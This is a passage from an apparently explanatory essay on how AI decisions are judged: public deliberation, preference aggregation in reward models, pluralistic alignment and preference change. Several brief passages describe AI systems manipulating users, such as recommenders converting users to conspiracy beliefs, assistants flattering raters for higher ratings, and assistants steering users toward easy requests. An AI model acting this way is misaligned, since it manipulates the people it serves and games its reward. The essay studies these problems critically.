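Another dispute is whether agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by a critic, Volpe, who points out that Habermas didn't think discussion should be steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair summary without sharing every view in it. If so, a developer can't tell from a high endorsement rate which policy the group wants.

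The system has so far handled groups of about five. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. They warn that large groups might get bland statements, or ones based on opinions that nobody expressed. The model that predicts rankings may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would distort their votes.

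In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) go further and have AI agents deliberate on their users' behalf. This would save people a lot of time. But the users don't hear the other side themselves, so the outcome is a prediction of what they would conclude if they did, and such predictions are hard to check.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to write a constitution for an AI model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 Americans contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275.

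They then scored each statement by how well it did with different groups of voters. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, and the score was

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

The organisers set the cut-off at 0.723 to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. A statement that 95% of one group and 75% of the other accept scores 0.71, just below the cut-off, even though a large majority supports it overall. According to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023), the result had 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's version.

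*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this, because either of the two groups can block a statement it dislikes. But it protects only groups that the software has identified. A minority of 3%, spread across both groups, could object unanimously and hardly affect the score.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, and did about as well on tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness. However, they had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its constitution, so the experiment doesn't show how often the public model's decisions matched what the public had asked for.

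The process was also closer to an open-ended survey than to a deliberative poll. Participants could vote on one another's proposals, but they didn't discuss them or question experts. The site required 30 votes before anyone could add a statement, and the average participant cast about 38, so most people probably did little more than the minimum.

Anthropic's later public consultation was also a survey. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it asked nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 about their hopes and fears for AI. The sample was far larger, but the survey measured the opinions people already held.

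### Deliberative polls on AI agents

Other companies have taken part in real deliberative polls. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes one from November 2025 that involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. In it, 503 people in the United States and India discussed how AI agents should behave. They received balanced information, questioned experts and talked in small groups on an online platform.

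They favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. But they were open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also preferred agents to ask users about their cultural norms rather than assume them. Under the approval rule, the travel agent would have had to check with the traveller before buying the $640 ticket.

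These findings are useful because they concern the kinds of decisions agents now make. But the announcement gives no before-and-after figures, so it doesn't show how much deliberation changed people's minds. People might also have asked for an approval step in an ordinary survey.

A month earlier, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had held a poll on AI regulation with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that the poll covered Colorado's law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about consumers, and that the lab compared participants with control groups. The lab planned a second forum on AI agents for 2026, with more companies.

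### Simulated assemblies

Real assemblies are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried simulating them. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues propose using a simulated citizens' assembly as a target for changing an AI model's preferences. The method has two stages. For each question with two possible outcomes, the researchers draw a set of citizen profiles from census data, with details such as age, gender and occupation. A language model then plays each citizen and votes for an outcome. The target is the share of votes:

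P(A preferred to B) = votes for A / number of citizens

If 35 of 50 simulated citizens choose A, a developer would train the model to prefer A with 70% probability. This preserves information about how divided the citizens are, which would be lost if the developer recorded only the winner.

But the citizens in this procedure only vote, without reading a briefing, questioning experts or hearing from one another. The result is a simulated opinion poll, even though the census profiles make it look like an assembly. Adding discussion might not be enough to fix this. *Artificial Utopia* (2025) calls it an open problem whether language models can represent how a citizens' assembly might change people's values.

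Jang and colleagues have since tested simulated deliberation directly. They began with 640 simulated Koreans and eight policy questions from national surveys. The simulated opinions differed from the real ones by 29 percentage points on average across demographic groups. In 110 comparisons where one real group favoured a policy more than another group did, the simulation got the direction right in 49 and reversed it in 51. The simulated people were also too alike. On the original survey questions, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers 4–8% of the time, compared with 46–47% for two simulated people.

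The researchers then recreated the Shin-Kori poll with six language models. For each model, they built 498 agents from real participants' records, had them read summaries of both sides' arguments, and put them in groups of six for three rounds of debate. As a check, they had the same agents write three rounds of arguments alone, seeing only their own earlier turns. The table shows the share of those taking a side who wanted to resume construction, for the real panel and two of the models.

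| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, but the real panel favoured resuming it. A company that had used any of these models as its standard would have adopted the opposite policy to the panel's.

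Perhaps the most serious problem with simulated deliberation is that it seems to lose the influence of other people's reasons, which is the main thing deliberation is supposed to add. The agents gave reasons on both sides, replied to each other and often changed their positions, but much the same shifts happened when no agent could see what the others had written. The agents were also less likely to change sides when the researchers attributed an argument to another participant than when they gave no source. When the researchers labelled the same argument as the agent's own earlier statement, 81–93% of agents switched to its side.

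These agents were fairly crude. Each was built from only five facts about a person plus a short briefing, the models ran with reasoning turned off, and the real session had moderators and experts. A richer simulation might do better, but developers would have to check it against real polls before relying on it. Jang and colleagues think simulated debates may be more useful for finding arguments that people can then examine. For example, an organiser could use them to look for gaps in a briefing.

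### How far to trust an assembly

Whoever writes the briefing can influence what participants conclude. Even in Anthropic's project, which had no briefing, the organisers wrote 21 example statements, decided which contributions to remove and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Hewitt and colleagues accept that no process can be completely free of bias.

Organisers can reduce the problem by having people with different interests check the materials, as academics and non-profits did for the forum on AI agents. They can also give participants more control. *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* describes a Danish assembly in which three experts with different perspectives answered questions instead of giving presentations, so that the participants defined the problems. A tougher test would be to give randomly chosen groups different briefings that had all passed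 the same checks. If the groups reached different verdicts, that would show that the result depended on the briefing.

A few hundred people may also be a poor guide to what millions think. With perfect random sampling, a percentage from 503 people has a margin of error of about 4 points, and one from 52 people about 14. The true uncertainty is larger because people in the same discussion group influence one another. People who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An AI-run assembly on AI policy could therefore lose many sceptics, whose objections are the most important to hear.

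The mix of people in each group also matters. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) notes that deliberation can widen or narrow disagreement, and cites Cass Sunstein's finding that like-minded people become more extreme when they talk to each other. Deliberative polls use mixed groups and moderators partly for this reason.

Even a perfectly chosen panel stops resembling the public once it has studied the subject. The NOAA panel feared that demanding surveys would have the same effect. Defenders can fairly reply that deliberation is supposed to change people's views, but a company that follows such a panel can then only claim to be doing what people would probably want after studying the question, not what the public wants now. Members of the public who never saw the evidence may reasonably ask to see it.

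Participants' views may also drift back after they go home. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues followed up the 2019 poll, one of the four in DeliberationBench, and found that participants' voting still differed from a control group's about a year later. Deliberation can therefore have lasting effects, but a difference in voting doesn't prove that participants' opinions on each policy lasted.

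If the opinions people form during deliberation later fade, whether those opinions are the better standard depends on why they faded. If people have forgotten relevant facts, the verdict they reached while deliberating may be the better standard. But if they went along with a persuasive group and later thought better of it, that verdict partly reflected the group's influence. Organisers could distinguish these cases by surveying people again after several months and testing what they remember.

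Assemblies usually settle policies, while AI agents make single decisions. Convening 500 people to choose a flight would be impractical, but an assembly can agree on a rule that a machine then applies to many cases. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper gives the example of kidney transplants in the United States, where patients, doctors and advocates helped design a new allocation formula that weighs ten factors. The process took 20 years, which suggests keeping this approach for important rules that will stay in use for a long time.

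For personal choices, an agent could give the user a small version of deliberation by setting out the options, their drawbacks and any facts the user seems to have missed. This is risky because the agent would choose the facts and no other participant would be there to object. An assembly could set rules for this, such as requiring the agent to mention the $790 ticket and the night-time closure and to ask before buying, but the traveller would still have to say whether avoiding twelve more hours of waiting is worth $150.

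## How are preferences combined when people disagree?

Every standard that covers more than one person uses an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one verdict. An assembly that votes on a rule for AI agents has chosen its procedure openly, but a standard can also have one that nobody chose. For instance, a company that tracks its share of thumbs-up ratings counts every click equally and ignores users who never click.

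Benchmarks, the shared tests that developers use to compare models, also contain such rules. Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes making them explicit. A measure such as accuracy would get the weight

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

where w₁ depends on how much the first group of people cares about accuracy, and a₁ is how much that group counts. The proposal is purely theoretical, and somebody still has to choose a₁. But writing the formula out makes it obvious that leaving a group out means giving it a weight of zero.

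Suppose a user asks an assistant for a scathing review of a café they have never visited. The user wants a convincing review, the café's owner doesn't want it written, and the public wants reviews it can trust. A standard based only on users' ratings gives the owner and the public no weight, so the most convincing fake scores best. A standard that uses the public's views might rule out the review altogether. Measuring the user's preferences more accurately wouldn't tell us which standard to use.

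### A vote without a winner

Even when we know whose preferences count, there may be no clear winner. Suppose three colleagues have to take the same flight. They can choose a cheap one with a long layover, a quick one that costs more, or one that leaves the next day.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cheap | Quick | Next-day |
| Ben | Quick | Next-day | Cheap |
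| Chloe | Next-day | Cheap | Quick |

Ana and Chloe prefer the cheap flight to the quick one. Ana and Ben prefer the quick flight to the next-day one. Ben and Chloe prefer the next-day flight to the cheap one. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent. If an agent holds a vote between two flights, and then between the winner and the third, the order of the votes decides the result. Starting with cheap against quick leads to the next-day flight, while starting with quick against next-day leads to the cheap one.

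A cleverer voting rule can't remove every problem of this kind. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow, who later co-chaired the NOAA panel on surveys, published a proof that no rule for turning people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- The group ranking never goes round in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
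- The group's order for two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always decide the group's.

Fair group decisions can still be possible despite the theorem. With only two options, majority voting meets all the conditions. Cycles also disappear when people disagree along a single dimension, such as how long an answer should be. If everyone has an ideal length and likes other lengths less the further they are from it, the middle person's ideal will beat or tie with any other length in a majority vote.

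Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings. A rule that used strength of preference might escape it, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that such a rule would have to compare strength between people, not just measure each person's preferences on a separate scale.

### Strong and weak preferences

Suppose 51 users each gain 1 unit of benefit from answer A, and 49 users each gain 10 from answer B. Answer A wins a majority vote, although the total benefit is 51 units from A and 490 from B.

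*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from richer families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users have slightly less to read, but poorer students miss information they may need to afford college.

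Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For example, if stronger feelings counted for more, a small group that passionately wanted an assistant to insult its enemies could outweigh a large majority that mildly objected.

Comparisons carry some information about the strength of preferences, because people choose less reliably when they care less. Suppose the 100 users choose by the Bradley–Terry formula described earlier, with their gains as the score differences. Each of the 51 who prefer A picks it only 73% of the time, while the 49 who prefer B pick it almost every time. A then gets about 37% of the votes and loses. But comparisons can barely distinguish strong preferences from even stronger ones, since someone who gains 10 from B picks it more than 99.9% of the time, and so does someone who gains 100.

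### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that developers who train a reward model on many people's comparisons are, in effect, using the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

Suppose five raters rank three answers. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

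| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers answer A to each of the other answers, but the reward model gives answer B the highest score. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, and B has the most wins.

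B leads only because the raters also ranked C, which nobody put first. If they had compared only A and B, A would have won with 60%. The Borda count therefore violates Arrow's condition that the order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. A developer could change which of two answers a reward model scores higher just by changing the other answers that raters see.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the three who prefer A claimed to like C better than B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. Paid raters may have little reason to lie, but a company or political group that cared about an assistant's behaviour might have one.

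The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real training data are limited and uneven, so the Borda count only approximates what developers' reward models do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried giving each answer a range of scores instead of one, so that disagreement stays visible. Their data mixed comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, without labels. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Using the bottom of each answer's range instead reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts fell only from 68% to 66%. Using the bottom of the range is another aggregation rule, one that gives most weight to the least favourable judgments.

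### How much can comparisons lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average benefit people can lose when a method learns only from comparisons. They define a method's *distortion* as the largest value, over all possible populations, of

(highest average benefit available) / (average benefit the method achieves)

A distortion of 1 would be perfect, while a distortion of 3 means people could get a third of the benefit they might have had.

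The analysis gives each person a value between 0 and 1 for each answer. People choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, and everyone has the same β, which measures how reliably they pick what they value more. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

even with unlimited data. When β is 5, someone choosing between a worthless answer and a perfect one picks the perfect one 99.3% of the time, and D is about 2.5.

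The proof uses a population whose comparisons don't reveal its best option. With β at 5, suppose 20% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A then gives an average benefit of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. But the minority's strong preferences almost exactly balance the majority's weak ones, so A wins only about half its comparisons. The other answers also split evenly with one another, so when there are many answers, a method has almost no chance of finding A.

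Collecting several comparisons from each person could help, because a method might then detect that the same people keep choosing A. But the standard methods don't use that information, and Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to those methods.

The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback with *Nash learning*, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. For the three colleagues, that mix would give each flight a one-in-three chance.

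| Method | If the assistant can give any answer | If it must stay close to its original behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Ordinary training on a reward model | More than D, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with β |

With β at 5, D² is about 6.4. The exponential losses can arise when raters mostly compare answers with one popular answer that the original assistant rarely gives. The reward model then ranks the remaining answers by how well they do against the popular one, and may put an answer ahead of a much better one.

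Chatbot Arena fits its scores in the same way, so its top model could in theory give users much less benefit on average than a model further down. But these are worst cases, and real populations may be far from them. The theoretical result also depends on everyone having the same β and the same scale from 0 to 1.

### Asking how much better

Developers can learn how strongly people feel more directly by asking them. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers need *cardinal* feedback, which records how much better one answer is than another, as well as *ordinal* feedback, which records only which is better.

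In the paper's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, and another improves the style of two harmless answers. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one, even if the medical correction matters hundreds of times more. In the paper's proof, two developers agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm that uses only comparisons would choose the same model for both, and that model would be wrong for one of them.

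Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. The labelers reported that naming an amount took only about 6–10% longer than choosing an answer. To put everyone on a similar scale, the researchers divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. They then trained models to match the scaled differences.

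In one test, two models differed on just three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, and training on comparisons did so 83% of the time. In a larger test, the two methods chose the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the researchers gave more weight to cases where labelers would pay more, the payment method led 56.7% to 52.8%. The payment method did worse on style, which fits the argument, because a model that concentrates on serious errors has less room to improve its wording.

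Nobody paid, so these figures have the same weaknesses as other hypothetical payments. Whitfill and Slocum also aimed to serve only the developer's preference. Their method can show that a labeler cares more about a medical error than about a clumsy sentence, but not that one labeler cares more about the error than another does.

### Comparing one person with another

In the example with 51 and 49 users, we added up gains as if everyone's were measured in the same units. But multiplying all of one person's gains by ten would not change that person's choices, even between gambles. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparisons of satisfaction between people therefore have no scientific basis. Harsanyi thought we could make such comparisons by imagining ourselves in other people's places, since people are alike in many ways. Most of us do this when we give a seat to someone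 on crutches, though it is harder with strangers' opinions of chatbot answers.

If everybody is given the same scale, so that each person's largest gain counts as 1, adding up the gains from two options is the same as taking a majority vote. In the example, A then wins by 51 to 49. Equal scales therefore discard the information we were trying to keep about how much more some people gain than others.

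Dividing each labeler's figures by their standard deviation has a similar effect. It stops rich labelers from counting for more just because they name larger sums, which is the problem with payments described earlier. But it also removes real differences, so someone who cares deeply about most answers counts no more than someone who barely cares about any.

Assuming that everyone has the same β is another way to choose a scale. If two people care equally but one reads more carefully and chooses more consistently, the formula will assign stronger preferences to the careful reader.

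### More than one correct answer

Sometimes a system doesn't have to choose one answer for everyone. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three alternatives, each with a different standard for a correct decision. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate them with a hypothetical city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. There, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

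Under *Overton pluralism*, a correct answer presents all the reasonable views. An evaluator can check what share of people's views the answer includes, and what share of the views in the answer are ones people hold. Suppose people hold three views on car-free streets, and an answer lists two of them plus two that nobody holds. It scores 67% on the first check and 50% on the second. Without the second check, a model could improve its score by inventing opinions.

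Covering more viewpoints isn't the same as being moderate. *Coordinates of Capability* reports research in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality. Someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues include those with suggestive evidence or support from a significant part of the population, and warn that a careless definition could give weak claims the same standing as strong ones.

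Under *distributional pluralism*, a model should give each answer as often as people do, so it would favour no change 20% of the time. This standard applies only to many replies together, so no single reply can be right or wrong by it. It suits a model that predicts survey results, but a resident who wants advice gains little from an opinion picked at random.

Matching the whole population can also hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other favour an option. A model that swapped the two figures would still match the overall 50% but misrepresent both groups.

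Under *steerable pluralism*, a correct answer faithfully follows a perspective that someone has specified. For example, if someone asks a model about car-free streets and tells it to put people with limited mobility first, the model should apply that priority to every part of the question. If the perspective belongs to a group, evaluators should compare the answer with what members of the group say, because a model that changes its answer when someone names a group may just be repeating a stereotype.

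*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts adapting to an individual user as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate problem, because a model can predict one person's tastes without representing disagreement in the population. Adapting to each user can remove some conflicts. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) describe two equally common types of user and two possible answers. Each type values a different answer and gets no benefit from the other. Any single policy for everyone gives an average benefit of 0.5, while giving each type its preferred answer raises the average to 1.

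They also tested a method that adapts to groups, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The groups overlapped, so a young coffee expert, for example, belonged to more than one. For the worst-served group in each run, distortion averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning trained on everyone's preferences. Serving the four coffees at random, with no training, gave 1.12, so the worst-served group did worse under Nash learning than under random choice.

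The simulated raters in this test always chose the coffee they had rated higher. The theory sets no upper limit on distortion in that case, and the actual losses were very mild by comparison, at least for coffee. The study was exploratory, and the researchers had seen some of the data before they chose the groups.

Adapting to users doesn't help when one decision binds everybody. A city can't expand its car-free streets only for the residents who want that, and a hospital can't give the same kidney to two patients. Adapting to users also leaves out people who aren't users. An assistant that adapted perfectly to the person requesting the fake review would serve the café's owner worse.

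### Technical and moral disagreements

Better evidence could settle several of these disputes. Researchers can check how closely real training data match the assumptions behind the Borda result, and they can measure distortion wherever they have people's ratings as well as comparisons. They can also test whether the sums of money labelers name predict what they later choose or pay.

Evidence can't show whose preferences should count, or whether large gains for a few people outweigh small gains for many. In the example with 51 and 49 users, two developers could accept every number and still disagree, because one might count votes and choose A while the other added up the gains and chose B. Similarly, Nash learning guarantees a higher average benefit in the worst case than ordinary training does, but that is a reason to use it only if average benefit is the right goal. Someone who cares most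 about the worst-served group might prefer random coffee.

Some moral choices look like technical ones. Putting labelers on a common scale determines how much each person's feelings count, even though it seems like routine data cleaning. Wu and Bodhwani point out that under equal weighting of viewpoints, which seems neutral, splitting one viewpoint into two can increase its influence when nobody has changed their mind. If an analyst divided the residents who want exemptions into those who would exempt taxis and those who would exempt delivery vans, equal weighting would give that side half the total instead of a third.

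## Should AI decisions be judged by something other than preferences?

The rules for combining preferences take those preferences as given, but an AI system that talks to people every day can change what they want. It can then satisfy people by getting them to want what it gives them. To distinguish this from satisfying the preferences they already had, a preference standard has to specify whether decisions are judged by the preferences people started with, the ones they have now or the ones they end up with.

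Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how much depends on that choice. In one example, a recommender system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or leave him alone. Bob initially scores conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he becomes a believer, he scores conspiracy theories at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops showing them to him, he returns to his original scores.

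The table adds up his scores over ten recommendations.

| Preferences used to judge the system | It always shows conspiracy theories | It never does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original ones | −1,000 | 100 |
| Those he has at the time of each recommendation | 800 | 100 |
| Those he has at the end | 1,000 | 100 |

The system should leave Bob alone if it is judged by his original preferences, but convert him if it is judged by his final ones. If each recommendation is judged by his preferences at the time, the better choice depends on how long the system runs. Over n recommendations, converting him scores −100 + 100(n − 1), because he dislikes only the first one, and leaving him alone scores 10n. Converting him therefore scores higher once there are at least three recommendations.

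Developers already use standards that resemble the last two rows. When they train a recommender system to collect clicks over a long period, they count each click by what the user wants at that moment. People rate an assistant's answers after reading them, so an assistant can get higher ratings by persuading or flattering the rater, which is one explanation for sycophancy.

Serving people's original preferences can trap them, even though it looks safer. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him believing in them and pull him back if he stopped. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

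Developers could instead make the system look only one step ahead, so that it has no incentive to change people's preferences for later gain. However, it would then ignore long-term harms that a more far-sighted system would avoid, such as the loss of users' trust when it shows them clickbait.

The most cautious rule that Carroll and colleagues consider lets a system act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. This protects Bob. But suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so the rule also forbids the nudge.

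Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but wouldn't want the recommender to convert Bob. No formula that uses only the scores can produce both answers, so the difference must lie in something the scores leave out, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true or whether exercise does Diana good.

These toy examples show that each of the eight rules in the paper can fail, but not how often real systems change what people want. The model also has no direct way to record people's wishes about their own future wishes. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Some time later, she asks it to forget that and order some. Her first request covered exactly this situation, but that alone doesn't show that it should still bind her.

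### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

A system can also change what people want by limiting what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call preferences formed this way *adaptive preferences*. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum used the idea to argue that deprived people may learn to want little, so their contentment is poor evidence that others are treating them well.

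Suppose every booking agent hides flights like the $790 one. After a few years, the traveller may stop expecting short layovers and say they are happy with long ones. A survey would then show that the agents gave travellers what they wanted.

Asking what an informed traveller would want helps because the traveller lacks a fact. It helps less when someone's preferences have changed without their learning anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when preferences change through drift, deliberate choice or an oppressive environment, the later ones are no better informed than the earlier ones. Adapting to circumstances isn't always bad, either. For example, a runner who injures a knee and comes to love swimming doesn't need that new preference corrected.

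Perhaps, then, we should judge how a preference changed. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, because people form their preferences partly by acting and using tools. For example, people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong view beforehand. Schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, so a ban on all influence would make little sense.

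Kanwal and Tran propose five conditions for acceptable changes in people's values. The values should stay coherent as they develop, people should endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes should rest on sound knowledge. Manipulation should be limited, and the process should leave people better able to deal with uncertainty.

Reflective endorsement doesn't settle Bob's case, because he would endorse his conversion after it happened but not before. Requiring sound knowledge works better, since it rules out the conversion if the conspiracy theories are false. But this requirement judges the change by whether Bob's new beliefs are true, whatever he prefers, so a standard that includes it no longer relies on preferences alone.

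### Norms that fit the job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues move further away from preferences. They criticise four assumptions that they find behind most work on aligning AI:

1. *People's behaviour roughly maximises a score that represents their preferences.* People in fact make systematic mistakes. They may also be unable to rank two options that serve different values, such as a career and a friendship.
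2. *Rational agents maximise their expected score, so we should design and analyse AI systems as if they did too.* Rationality doesn't require this, and the theory doesn't say which preferences are acceptable.
3. *An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.* Those preferences change, conflict from one situation to the next, and may be ones that nobody should help with.
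4. *An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.* Adding up what people say they prefer may not track their welfare or treat them fairly.

The third assumption can give an assistant a reason to steer its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy, if the assistant earns a score on each task and tries to maximise the total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that work hard within a task but have no preference between tasks, though they say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

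The fourth has a well-known argument behind it. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that if every person and the AI system follow the usual axioms of expected utility, share the same beliefs, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its score must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

The proof is sound, so critics have to reject one of its premises. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rational agents must follow the axioms. They also warn that the preferences developers collect may not be the kind the theorem is about. If most users say they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted stories, that is good evidence of what they would enjoy, but it leaves out what the writers are owed. Giving copyright holders a veto might be fairer than adding up votes.

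Their alternative is to judge an AI system by norms suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate. A general assistant should meet the standards we would expect of a good human assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It gives their lasting values some priority over a passing request, lets those values change but doesn't manipulate them, and refuses to harm others.

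Companies already do something like this. They often ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, which differs from asking whether they personally like it. On this view, the ratings are data from which a model learns a norm.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept preferences as the standard for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against comfort. On the choice between the $640 and $790 tickets, they could therefore agree with someone who judges decisions only by preferences. But an AI's role can add duties that the user wouldn't notice it neglecting, such as mentioning the $790 ticket to a traveller who doesn't know it exists.

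The difficulty is that somebody has to choose the norms. If everyone affected must agree, the choice depends on people's preferences about norms, and all the problems of combining preferences return. For example, if a user wants a scathing review of a café they have never visited, a rule against such reviews needs either the user's agreement, which they could refuse, or a majority that can overrule them.

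People often agree on a general rule more easily than on a particular case, because they don't know which side of the next case they will be on. Someone who reviews cafés today may open one next year, so agreement on a rule against fake reviews is plausible. This doesn't help where people know which side they will always be on.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, raise a different objection to negotiated norms. If the people negotiating hold harmful values, they may simply adopt those values as norms. Kazeev and Phan want some limits that no negotiation can remove.

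### Good results within fixed limits

Kazeev and Phan propose that an AI system should be as competent as possible within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They choose these four because evaluators can compare each one with something other than approval:

| Requirement | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Competence | Results that evaluators chose to measure in advance, such as whether a patient recovered |
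| Accuracy | The facts, for example by scoring the system's forecasts |
| Honesty | The system's own estimate of what is true |
| Lawfulness | Whether rules apply predictably and equally to everyone |

People can still disagree about much within these limits, including how to weigh economic growth against conservation, and an AI system should adapt to their views. If it can't help without breaking a limit, it can refuse.

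In support, Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which many people hold views that an AI system shouldn't adopt. For example, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. Some of their other evidence is weaker. They report that 68% of Europeans think bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but a person can believe that and still disapprove of it.

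Judging AI decisions by their results avoids rewarding a decision just because people like it. A patient who likes a bad treatment plan may rate it highly but will not recover any faster. However, we still have to decide which results matter. Advice about education could aim at higher earnings, more independence or better citizens. Kazeev and Phan reply that this depends on the user's goal, and that people may legitimately differ when the goal is in dispute. This is sensible, but it means that the target still depends on preferences, and competence measures how well the system reaches it.

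This matters when the user's goal is the problem. Kazeev and Phan use the physical punishment of children as an example of a widespread view that AI shouldn't endorse, and note that it is still legal at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. Suppose a parent in one of them asks how to make a child obey. Accuracy requires the system to be truthful about the harm that hitting does. But if the parent still wants to go ahead, none of the four requirements clearly rules out helping. Kazeev and Phan say that other safety limits on lawful but harmful requests would remain. Any refusal would come from those limits, which depend on a judgment that the child's interests count too.

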